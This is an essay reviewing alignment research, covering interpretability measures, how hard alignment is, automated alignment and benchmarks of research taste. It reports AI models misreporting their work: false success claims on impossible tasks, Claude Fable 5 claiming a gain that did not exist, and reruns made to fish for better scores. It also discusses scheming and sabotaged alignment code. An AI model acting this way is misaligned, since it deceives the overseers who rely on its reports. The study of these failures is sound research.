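The field took so long to find out what SAEs could do because it measured them poorly. Reconstruction error was easy to compute and improve, but researchers had no agreed way to infer from it how well they understood a model. Better measures would have revealed the limits of SAEs sooner, but would not have removed them. When DeepMind finally used such measures, SAEs mostly did worse than simpler methods wherever the target was known in advance.

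The reverse-engineering analogy is weaker than the biological one. It depends on recovering nearly all of a readable original, and a network never had one. Google DeepMind sees no sign that SAE error is going away, and larger SAEs keep revealing concepts that smaller ones missed. The team has the impression that networks have some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, there may be no equivalent of source code that is much shorter than the network itself.

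Biologists are used to working with incomplete knowledge. The successes of interpretability look more like Benzer's work on flies than Brenner's wiring diagram of the worm, because researchers change something inside a model and observe the effect. But no one has yet proven that a network has natural units. A plant cell has a wall visible under a microscope, whereas researchers still disagree about whether the units of a network are neurons, directions or something else. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field lacks a clear account of what a circuit is.

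Neurons like those Cammarata studied would make a fair test because they are part of the network itself, so explaining them involves no reconstruction error. One team could write explanations of a model's neurons, and another could use those explanations to find a hidden goal or predict how the model behaves in situations that don't look like tests. If the explanations also did worse than probes and steering, it would be hard to keep attributing the poor results to the way they were measured.

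## Which past achievement does alignment most resemble?

Researchers who disagree about interpretability often disagree about how hard alignment is. Olah once drew the possible levels of difficulty as a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Apollo was the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is the question, unsolved since 1971, of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

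The answer largely determines what to do. If alignment is like making steam engines safe, developers can keep testing their models and fixing what goes wrong. If it is like Apollo, governments should be ready to spend about as much as Apollo cost, roughly $200 billion in today's money. If it is like P versus NP, no amount of spending can guarantee a solution by a particular date, and it makes sense to stop building more powerful systems until somebody has the missing idea.

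In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment methods, puts most of the faults seen so far at the easy end of the scale. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned and that developers can train away any fault they can easily detect. But he sees little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo program. People can still read what today's models do and judge whether it is acceptable, so nobody has yet had to oversee a system whose work is too complex to judge.

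### Counting person-years

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley (2026) tried to place alignment on the scale by estimating how many years of full-time work each achievement took. He had AI models research the figures.

| Problem | Work counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | Safety only | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry to the end of Apollo, 1903–1972 | Everything | 3.3–3.7 million |
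| P versus NP, 1971–2026 | Work so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| Alignment and AI safety, 2001–2026 | Work so far | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley then asked how far the older projects had got after the same amount of work. Steam safety passed 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had safety valves, the first two laws of thermodynamics and a decade of boiler inspections. By 27,000 person-years, they had almost finished. Rocketry passed the same two totals in 1945 and 1954, when a good rocket flew 200 miles and crashed. Alignment seemed to him less advanced than steam safety and more advanced than rocketry, so he put its difficulty between the two. He guessed that alignment is about 10 per cent complete.

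These figures depend heavily on what Dearnaley counts. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years in steam safety. Without them the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500, and alignment, with a middle estimate of 10,000, has already passed it. The figure for inspectors is doubtful because Dearnaley describes 500 to 1,500 people working for 45 years, which comes to between 22,500 and 67,500 person-years unless most of them joined late in the period.

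His count for steam excludes the work of making engines powerful, but his count for rockets includes everything, because he could not separate the work that kept astronauts alive from the work that got them to the Moon. If 1 per cent of the rocketry work had been purely about safety, it would have taken about 35,000 person-years, hardly more than his total for steam.

The range for alignment is wide because the AI models gave different estimates of how many part-time and academic researchers to add to a count of full-time ones. The guess that alignment is 10 per cent complete, which Dearnaley says is only a gut feeling, matters even more. If it is right, the whole job will take between 36,000 and 270,000 person-years, which is between steam and Apollo. If alignment is only 1 per cent complete, the total could reach 2.7 million, close to Apollo. If it is half complete, the total is between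 7,200 and 54,000, about the same as steam.

P versus NP doesn't fit on a scale of effort. Dearnaley arbitrarily guesses that a proof will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, which overlaps with his range for steam. He concludes that beyond Apollo the scale instead measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that hiring more people can't produce. Person-years can't show whether alignment is that kind of problem. If it is, most of the work so far may not have brought a solution any closer.

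Dearnaley's calculations are more useful for planning. The field has been growing by about 20 per cent a year. Five more years at that rate would bring the total work done to about 2.5 times today's amount, which would take alignment from 10 per cent complete to 25 per cent if progress keeps pace with effort. Growth of 50 per cent a year would take it only to 40 per cent. Dearnaley therefore wants to gain time as well as hire people. He expects AI systems to do more of the work, but says they may help less with alignment than with other research, because misaligned models have sabotaged alignment code in experiments and people will need to check AI work carefully.

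A count of person-years also leaves out how many attempts the engineers had. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and is said to have driven it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes. A developer who makes a comparable mistake with a system much more capable than people may not get to build another, so even a problem that takes no more work than the steam engine could be deadly. Some readers objected that Olah's steam engine category must already imply that retries are possible, while another thought the scale measured only total effort. The scale combines effort with the chance to retry, and alignment could rank differently on each.

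### Breakthroughs and small improvements

A similar disagreement arose in the comments on the 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of course. Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would benefit the world, especially before he had developed it. In Ngo's view, a whole generation of safety researchers had given up on solving misalignment and settled for reducing the risk a little at a time.

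Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from work of this modest kind, so people who think it can succeed should generally prefer it. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks partial methods could greatly reduce the risk. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) also doesn't expect a single brilliant idea, and recommends many imperfect layers of protection.

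Many small improvements can together remove most of a risk. If ten measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, about 11 per cent of the original risk is left, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. This requires the measures to stop different failures. If all ten stop the same ones, 80 per cent is left.

Ngo later narrowed his claim, saying he does not think that everyone will die unless somebody finds a deep theory of intelligence. But he said he can't tell whether engineering methods such as RLHF have done more good than harm, whereas research aimed at understanding seems reliably good to him. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about deep truths also helped create the danger. Ngo answered that AI advanced fastest once researchers stopped trying to understand thought and started optimising scores, though he admitted that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight.

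Both sides appeal to history, and both appeals are weaker than they sound. Ngo again names only successes. On the other side, the fields that advance by small steps may be the ones where somebody has already solved the main problem. In a separate discussion, one commenter listed medicine, computer chess and deep learning as fields where people improve many parts separately and the gains combine. Another replied that in such fields the hard central problem had already been solved. The first answered that many people in deep learning had not noticed when it was solved, so alignment researchers might not notice either. A mechanical engineer added from experience that the difficulty with a new surgical robot is usually finding out what it has to do, and that even the best design will be wrong if the requirements are wrong.

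Neither side has yet made the case it needs to win the argument. Ngo would have to name a failure that no collection of partial methods can prevent, and give some reason to think open-ended research will find the remedy in time. Shah and Nanda would have to show that their methods prevent different failures, and that the gains carry over to systems more capable than the ones they tested.

How researchers judge their work could also bias the result. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability takes extra effort and must then compete on measurable tasks with methods that don't examine the model's internals, so research survives if it does well on the task, whether or not it explains anything. That is a real drawback of insisting on baselines. But researchers who had no such test spent years improving sparse autoencoders without learning what the autoencoders were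 useful for.

### What if nobody can see the mistake?

Incremental progress works best when people can tell which steps were mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues (2026) argue that alignment researchers may lose this ability just when they need it most. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as a method of oversight.

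They criticize the plan that many AI companies rely on, in which each generation of AI systems does much of the research needed to align the next. This research has to produce an *overall safety assessment*, their term for an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. They think this assessment could be badly wrong yet look convincing to everyone, even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming and do not sabotage anything.

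Bowkis and colleagues compare this with the aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and back, and slowly turned the apparatus. If the Earth was moving through an aether at the speed of its orbit, the two sets of waves should have shifted against each other by about 0.4 of a wavelength. The actual shift was less than a twentieth of that. Bowkis and colleagues say that this experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to give up the aether.

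The correction took eighteen years, longer than their summary suggests. Hendrik Lorentz kept the aether by proposing that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect, and only later did Einstein make the aether unnecessary. But the delay helps their argument, because physicists could be wrong for eighteen years, and astronomers could look for Vulcan for half a century, without hurting anyone. A company that wrongly concludes that a system is safe will release it, and may find the error only when the system does serious harm.

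Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. A *crisp* task has a clear test of success, like proving a theorem. A *fuzzy* task has no such test, though people may still do it well. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear test and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much researchers can learn about a large, dangerous model from an experiment on a small, harmless one, and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort.

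People already make mistakes on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI researcher's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and recognise the test. Agents can also write far more papers than anyone has time to review carefully. Current models already misreport their work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible programming tasks, the model falsely reported success in 29 per cent of cases.

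Iteration might still expose such errors in AI capability research, because a developer can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. The equivalent in alignment would be to give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does.

### Ten papers and one assumption

The assessment could be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven idea, such as the theory that a model's behaviour comes from personas it learned in pretraining, an error in that idea could undermine all of them.

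Suppose that a system is equally likely to be scheming or not before any tests, and that ten papers each report one test of it. A system that is not scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. A system that has passed all ten therefore has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming.

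Now suppose that every test relies on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system passes them all. The probability that a scheming system passes all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that a system which passed is scheming becomes 0.101/1.101, or about 9 per cent. That is more than ninety times the first answer. Another ninety tests of the same kind would leave it at 9 per cent, whereas a single test that did not need the assumption would bring it down to about 5. The same sum applies to Barak's layers of protection, which are much weaker than they look if one trick gets past all of them.

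In practice, assessors don't have a list of shared assumptions. Papers by one AI model share its training data and blind spots, and human reviewers also share biases. An assessor could rely on only a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever picked them. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing forms of scalable oversight can help much. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, which are easier to recombine than probabilities that depend on one another in unknown ways.

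They show that an assessment can fail in this way, but not how often it will. They acknowledge that human research has correlated errors too, and the claim that AI research will have more is a prediction.

### Can each generation teach researchers about the next?

Some researchers think alignment has plenty of feedback. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He expects developers to fail many times, survive, and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He argues that no single new model will be able to take over, because progress is smooth and new models need enormous capital. An aligned model can then help align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Leike also says Anthropic can improve its safeguards step by step along with its models.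 But he adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since today's models aren't really superhuman.

Hubinger replied to Garriga-Alonso that a misaligned model could quietly align its successor to its own goals and leave any takeover to that successor. He also expects the steps between generations to get larger, because capability is growing exponentially. Another commenter replied that this depends on how capability is measured. If each new model beats the previous one on a typical task about as often as that one beat its own predecessor, the gap is constant, and by measures of this sort progress had been roughly linear. The commenter still expected progress to speed up eventually, through an intelligence explosion in which AI systems do much of the research. But Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on whether people can still check a model's work, which none of these measures captures.

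His view would gain support if companies settled on their alignment methods before training a model, published a forecast of how often it would misbehave in use, and were right for several generations without changing the methods in between. It would also gain support if tests kept revealing serious faults before they appeared in public. The evidence so far is mixed. Training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour in quite different situations, but the method that Anthropic's automated researchers found on small models had no clear effect on a large one. Even an unbroken run of successes would be weak evidence until it was long, because a method that fails in a quarter of all generations still has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

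Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could count for or against their argument. One team would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with the help of AI. Agents could also forecast sets of related events, to test whether they can combine evidence that is not independent. If reviewers kept approving flawed papers, or the agents were consistently overconfident, the plan to automate alignment would look dangerous even if the AIs doing the research were honest. If reviewers found nearly all the errors, including kinds that nobody had warned them about, the plan would be much less worrying.

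Hubinger proposes creating feedback where it would otherwise be missing. Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a small model, called a *model organism* after the flies and worms that biologists study. Because they know what the fault is, they can check whether an audit finds it and whether a remedy removes it, and they can safely repeat these tests as often as they like. But somebody still has to judge how closely the planted fault resembles one that might arise by itself in a far more capable system, and Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a judgement on which experts may disagree.

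## How can good research taste be recognised before the results are in?

Le Verrier had to decide in 1859 whether to propose unseen matter near the Sun, and Delbrück had to decide around 1950 whether to spend years on a fungus. Neither could know how the work would turn out. Alignment researchers make the same kind of choice with less to guide them, because some of their questions may never get a clear answer. They call the ability to choose well *research taste*, and several of them have tried to describe it. Others have begun to measure it, mostly because they hope AI systems can take over more of the research.

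In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah defines taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda also includes every other open-ended decision in a project, such as which anomaly deserves attention, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations and when to give up. In his view, taste combines gut feeling, knowledge of the field, a sense of which problems matter and enough conviction to survive setbacks. He warns that people usually acquire the conviction before the judgement.

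Whether Eijkman had good taste depends on the definition. He went to Java to find the microbe that causes beriberi, but no such microbe exists, so he chose his problem badly by Olah's definition. But when his chickens suddenly recovered, he asked what they had been eating. That was excellent taste by Nanda's definition, and it mattered more than his choice of problem.

Taste is slow to learn because, as Olah points out, it often takes months to find out whether an idea was any good, so a researcher gets only a few such results a year. Suppose that half of the ideas in a field work out, but 60 per cent of one researcher's ideas do. To have an 80 per cent chance of spotting her talent, and only a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a random picker for a talented one, an observer would need the results of about 150 ideas. At four a year, that would take nearly forty years. Nanda adds that people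 learn faster when results come faster, so a researcher may become good at designing experiments long before becoming good at choosing projects. He also finds that taste often carries over poorly from other fields, which fits the pivot penalty.

Olah and Nanda both recommend shortcuts that rely on a mentor's judgement. A student can list some ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Or the student can predict the mentor's advice before asking for it. Students get far more feedback this way, but they learn the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. The machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy told Olah that he made most of his errors by listening to respected mentors, and that most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, because people whose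 ideas really were useless seldom give advice on research.

### Does a good idea sound like one?

Richard Ngo proposes a quicker test in *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*. Someone who has made a major breakthrough should be able to explain the central idea so that listeners easily see how important it would be if true, even if they don't believe it. Ngo's best examples are Einstein's claims that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Ngo also cites Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. One sign is that the paper never explains how it gets past the obstacles that defeated earlier attempts. Another is that the author can't say why the same argument wouldn't also prove that some easy problems are hard.

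Ngo applied this test to the ideas behind several alignment proposals and found none powerful enough to solve a hard version of the problem. Amplification, for example, relies on dividing a difficult question into easier ones. But people already do that whenever they evaluate something complicated, so any real insight would have to be about how to divide the question, and Ngo saw little progress on that. He wants everyone who proposes an alignment method to state which part of it is meant to overcome the main difficulty.

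The genetic code that Crick, Griffith and Orgel proposed in 1957 takes a minute to explain and gives exactly the right number of amino acids. It would have passed Ngo's test easily, but it was wrong. Ngo claims only that breakthroughs usually sound compelling, not that compelling ideas are usually right, so the test can at best eliminate bad ideas.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, doubts that it can safely do even that. He expects that nearly every great theory depended on an earlier step that didn't look like the right sort of idea at the time. He thinks Ngo risked hindsight bias by judging Einstein and Darwin by their mature theories. Ngo himself had listed two awkward cases. Turing's imaginary machine might have looked like a complicated mess before he proved anything with it, and physicists first saw the quantum as a trick to make their equations work. Shimi worries that researchers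 who applied the test early would throw away their "productive mistakes". Eijkman's false but fruitful belief in an antidote to beriberi was one such mistake.

Ngo replied that Einstein also needed years to turn his insights into theories, and Darwin needed decades. But he liked the idea of productive mistakes, and said he would be happy if people distinguished "I may have an idea big enough to solve alignment" from "I have very little grip on this problem, and this is the best direction I've got". That would save newcomers a lot of time. With that distinction made, Ngo's test works reasonably well for deciding which claims to believe, though Shimi is right that it's a poor way to decide what to work on.

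### Easy problems and workable attacks

John Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He uses two hypothetical new researchers, Alice and Bob, to explain how a field could end up like this without anybody being lazy. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when the sensors people rely on may have been tampered with. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she moves into governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. After this has happened enough times, most of the researchers left in the field are like Bob.

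Wentworth adds that people often turn away from a hard problem within seconds. In his example, a researcher called Carol briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, for example by saying that her work will help with the AI systems of the next few years. Wentworth would rather recruit people with about the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because in his experience physicists tend to see where to start.

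He says he takes the field's failure as given and isn't trying to persuade those who disagree. He also grants that Alice would leave and Bob would stay even if Bob's problem were the right one. His account therefore explains how a field could come to work mostly on easy problems, but not how to tell whether those problems matter.

Delbrück's career shows why good taste is hard to recognise in advance. Simplicity attracted him to both viruses and the fungus, so a rule against easy problems would have kept him from his greatest success. His group on the fungus consisted mainly of physicists, who found plenty of places to start, but this didn't help. The two projects differed in whether the simple organism contained what he wanted to understand.

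Advice from the mathematician Richard Hamming's 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, seems to support the opposite view, that Alice was right to leave. He said that a problem isn't important, however great the reward for solving it, unless somebody has a reasonable way to attack it.

Hamming's rule was a sensible one to apply to the problem of Mercury's orbit in 1859. Astronomers could look for Vulcan, the planet suspected of disturbing the orbit, by watching the Sun and photographing eclipses. Nobody yet had a way to find a replacement for Newton's law, so it made sense to look for the planet first. But the rule gives no reason to stop looking, because watching another eclipse was as practical in 1900 as in 1860. Having a way to attack a problem isn't evidence that it has the expected solution.

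The rule is also hard to use in a field without agreed methods, because people can't tell which attacks are reasonable. One alternative is to try to solve a small problem that would be easy for anyone who understood what was going on, such as Levine's game with one dimension and one coin. If researchers can't predict which way such a simple network will move, they have found a specific gap in their understanding.

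### Mathematics that comes before results

In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes the mistake that taught him his rules. As a student he was drawn to Bayesian machine learning, which represents a network's uncertainty by considering many possible settings of its parameters. He spent years mastering the subject and understood only at the end why it would never work. He had joined the field partly because of PILCO, then the only successful program that learned by building a model of its surroundings. PILCO succeeded because it estimated its own uncertainty, but that success turned out to be "sort of a one-off" that others could mostly not repeat.

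His first rule is to distrust any line of research that needs a lot of mathematics but offers promise instead of impressive results. He suspects that such ideas spread because they fascinate clever people. Singular learning theory also "tastes really badly" to him, although it reassures him that its researchers are wary of this danger.

Anyone who had applied Garriga-Alonso's rule in the summer of 1915 would have told Einstein to stop working on his theory of gravity. It used mathematics that few physicists knew and still failed to explain Mercury's orbit, but a few months later he had general relativity. The same advice would have been right for his thirty years of work on unified theories. A rule can fail in the most famous case and still be right nearly always, and this one suits machine learning especially well because a sceptic there can usually demand an experiment and see the outcome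 within weeks. Physicists in 1915 had few ways to test a theory of gravity.

The second rule is to distrust anything that appears only with infinite quantities, as opposed to very large ones. Fisher's diffusion equation for gene frequencies is exact only for an infinitely large population, yet it roughly predicted what happened to Buri's flies, with 16 parents in each generation. Assuming an infinite population was harmless there because a small one already behaved almost the same way, and Buri could check that it did. Garriga-Alonso admits a partial exception to the rule. The *neural tangent kernel* describes infinitely wide networks, and he thinks it probably misses something important about real ones, but it led to a practical recipe for setting up the training of large networks.

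### Do experienced researchers agree?

All of these rules depend on somebody's judgement, so it would help to know how reliable that judgement is. This has become a practical question because AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects. AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Companies that want models to do this work too need a way to tell whether they do it well.

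Baig, Joren and Benton published the first such test for AI safety, *TASTE*, in August 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of the researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair.

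Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve this, as agreement across all preferences was 49 per cent afterwards. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement was 59 per cent before discussion and 68 per cent after. However, these preferences supplied only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, and on the rest the researchers agreed no more often than chance.

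For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of the preferences. They had to compare scores from different people to make this estimate, because often nobody in the other group had scored both proposals. One researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the preferences. The 77 per cent also applies only to cases where a researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it, so it is weak evidence of how well experts choose between two proposals that both look reasonable.

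Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 28 per cent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, both readers found it confusing, or it was unclear how far it answered the question. A conversation can clear up these problems. In another 44 per cent, the researchers expected different results from an experiment, or weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Some of those disagreements will last until somebody runs the experiment.

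The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41 per cent. With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by ten points, so most of the models' scores can't be distinguished from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer. Models often gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, a factor the researchers had been told to ignore. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

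### When two experts agree, are they right?

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each identify it with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

Two researchers who were each right four times out of five (p = 0.8), which would be impressive, would agree with probability 0.68. Two who were each wrong four times out of five (p = 0.2) would agree just as often, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of researchers we have.

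Researchers' errors are also rarely independent. Stomach specialists in 1982 would have agreed overwhelmingly that bacteria don't cause ulcers, because they had all learned the same theory. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two people prefer different proposals, at least one must be wrong. Researchers who disagree 47 per cent of the time are therefore wrong at least 23.5 per cent of the time on average, even if their errors are correlated.

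Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE, so nobody knows which were best. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions other experiments in which experts at first rated ideas from language models above ideas from people, but the advantage narrowed once the ideas were carried out.

TASTE may also favour familiar ideas. Baig and colleagues selected proposals partly by how closely they resembled 93 that researchers had already written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They judged that this improved quality but acknowledge that it reduced novelty. They also asked the ten researchers to judge as mentors in that programme would. When models saw examples of earlier choices, they often just worked out which techniques a researcher liked. A model could therefore score well by learning what the mentors want. That would be useful if the model only had to stand in for a mentor's advice,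 but a mistake that all the mentors shared would go unnoticed.

### Learning taste from citations

Citations are a much larger source of judgements. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive over time, and taste as the ability to recognise and propose ideas with high potential impact.

They trained two kinds of model. The Judge was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations. It read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and received a reward for picking the more cited paper. The Thinker read one paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The Judge compared each idea with every other, and the reward for each idea was the share of its comparisons that it won. With eight ideas, for example, an idea that won five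 of its seven comparisons earned 5/7.

Training raised the accuracy of a Judge with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. The trained Judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. But GPT-5.4 reached 81.6 per cent with no special training, while GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance on TASTE. The two tests are too different to compare strictly, since Tong and colleagues chose papers with large gaps in citations between them. Still, it seems that a model can predict well which papers will attract attention even if its judgements don't match the preferences of alignment researchers.

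Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and the prestige of journals more than the quality of research. Hiding the authors' names and the journal from the Judge removes the most obvious shortcut, but it still learned from citation counts that fame had influenced. A more basic problem is that scientists cite work on popular topics more often. The paper that introduced the heat-loving bacterium from Yellowstone had attracted little attention by 1980, so a model that correctly predicted its citations would have ranked it low. Training strongly pushes the Thinker to imitate whatever the research community already rewards. Its ideas won more comparisons than those of untrained models, but AI models judged the comparisons and nobody carried out the ideas.

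### Predicting what researchers will do next

In IdeaTaste, published in November 2026, Zhong and colleagues gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

The team first measured whether a proposal drew on the same literature as some human paper. If each cites 10 papers and they share 4, the overlap is 4 out of 16 distinct papers, or 25 per cent. The team also measured whether the ideas matched in type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave rare matches more weight. A feature that matched half of the human papers had a weight of 1, and a feature that matched one in 32 had a weight of 5. To set a human level, the team compared the 2026 papers with one another in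 the same way.

On average the models reached 26 per cent of the human level for literature and 18 per cent for ideas. They often arrived at the same problems as people but seldom at the same approaches or plans. Collecting up to 17 times as many proposals barely narrowed the gap. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people writing in the summer of 2026 could read papers from that spring and the models could not.

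A model can do well on this test only by proposing what people went on to do, so the test rewards imitation. Around 1900, a proposal to isolate another bacterium from beriberi patients would have matched the work of many doctors, while Grijns's suggestion that the birds lacked something in their food would have matched almost nobody's. Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and had experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, so most of them were probably weak rather than overlooked discoveries. But these ratings are again opinions formed before any results, and an average can hide the rare proposal that turns out to matter.

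The scores also did not always rise with newer models. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 5.95 per cent for ideas with its best method, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored only 2.32 per cent. The human level was 13.56 per cent. The older model may have had better taste, or its proposals may have been vaguer and so matched more papers.

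Trehan and Chopra found that a model could easily appear to have taste. They took 19 recent machine learning papers and gave eight models 80 choices between a next step that the authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders, and picked the authors' suggestion both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of cases. In a small trial, people picked it 61 per cent of the time, though they saw each pair in only one order. But a program that chose whichever option used language closer to the paper's would have scored 80 per cent, more than any of the models, without assessing whether the research was worthwhile. Trehan and Chopra sensibly don't treat the authors' choices as correct and use the test only to describe what models prefer. At least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' suggestion on 24 of the 80 choices, so laboratories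 that relied on different models might still pursue the same research.

### Judging ideas by their results

The research group Epoch AI used a more expensive test, in which models carried out their own ideas. It asked two models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper that introduced that method.

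On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent, which Sol apparently achieved by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Feynman complained that researchers practising cargo cult science failed to report this sort of thing.

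The great advantage of this test over the others is that nobody's opinion decides the score. A model that found a better method by an unfashionable route would get full credit. The standard is harsh, though, because Epoch chose a human method already known to work. Presumably many people who try to invent such a method fail, so a fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and computing budget. The result also comes from a single problem, so it can't show how often either model would choose well.

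The test also doesn't separate good ideas from the skill to carry them out. Newer models still did not match the human paper, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it too, then gave up after several disappointing experiments. It had the right idea but lacked the judgement to keep going. Nanda's definition of taste includes that judgement, but Olah's does not.
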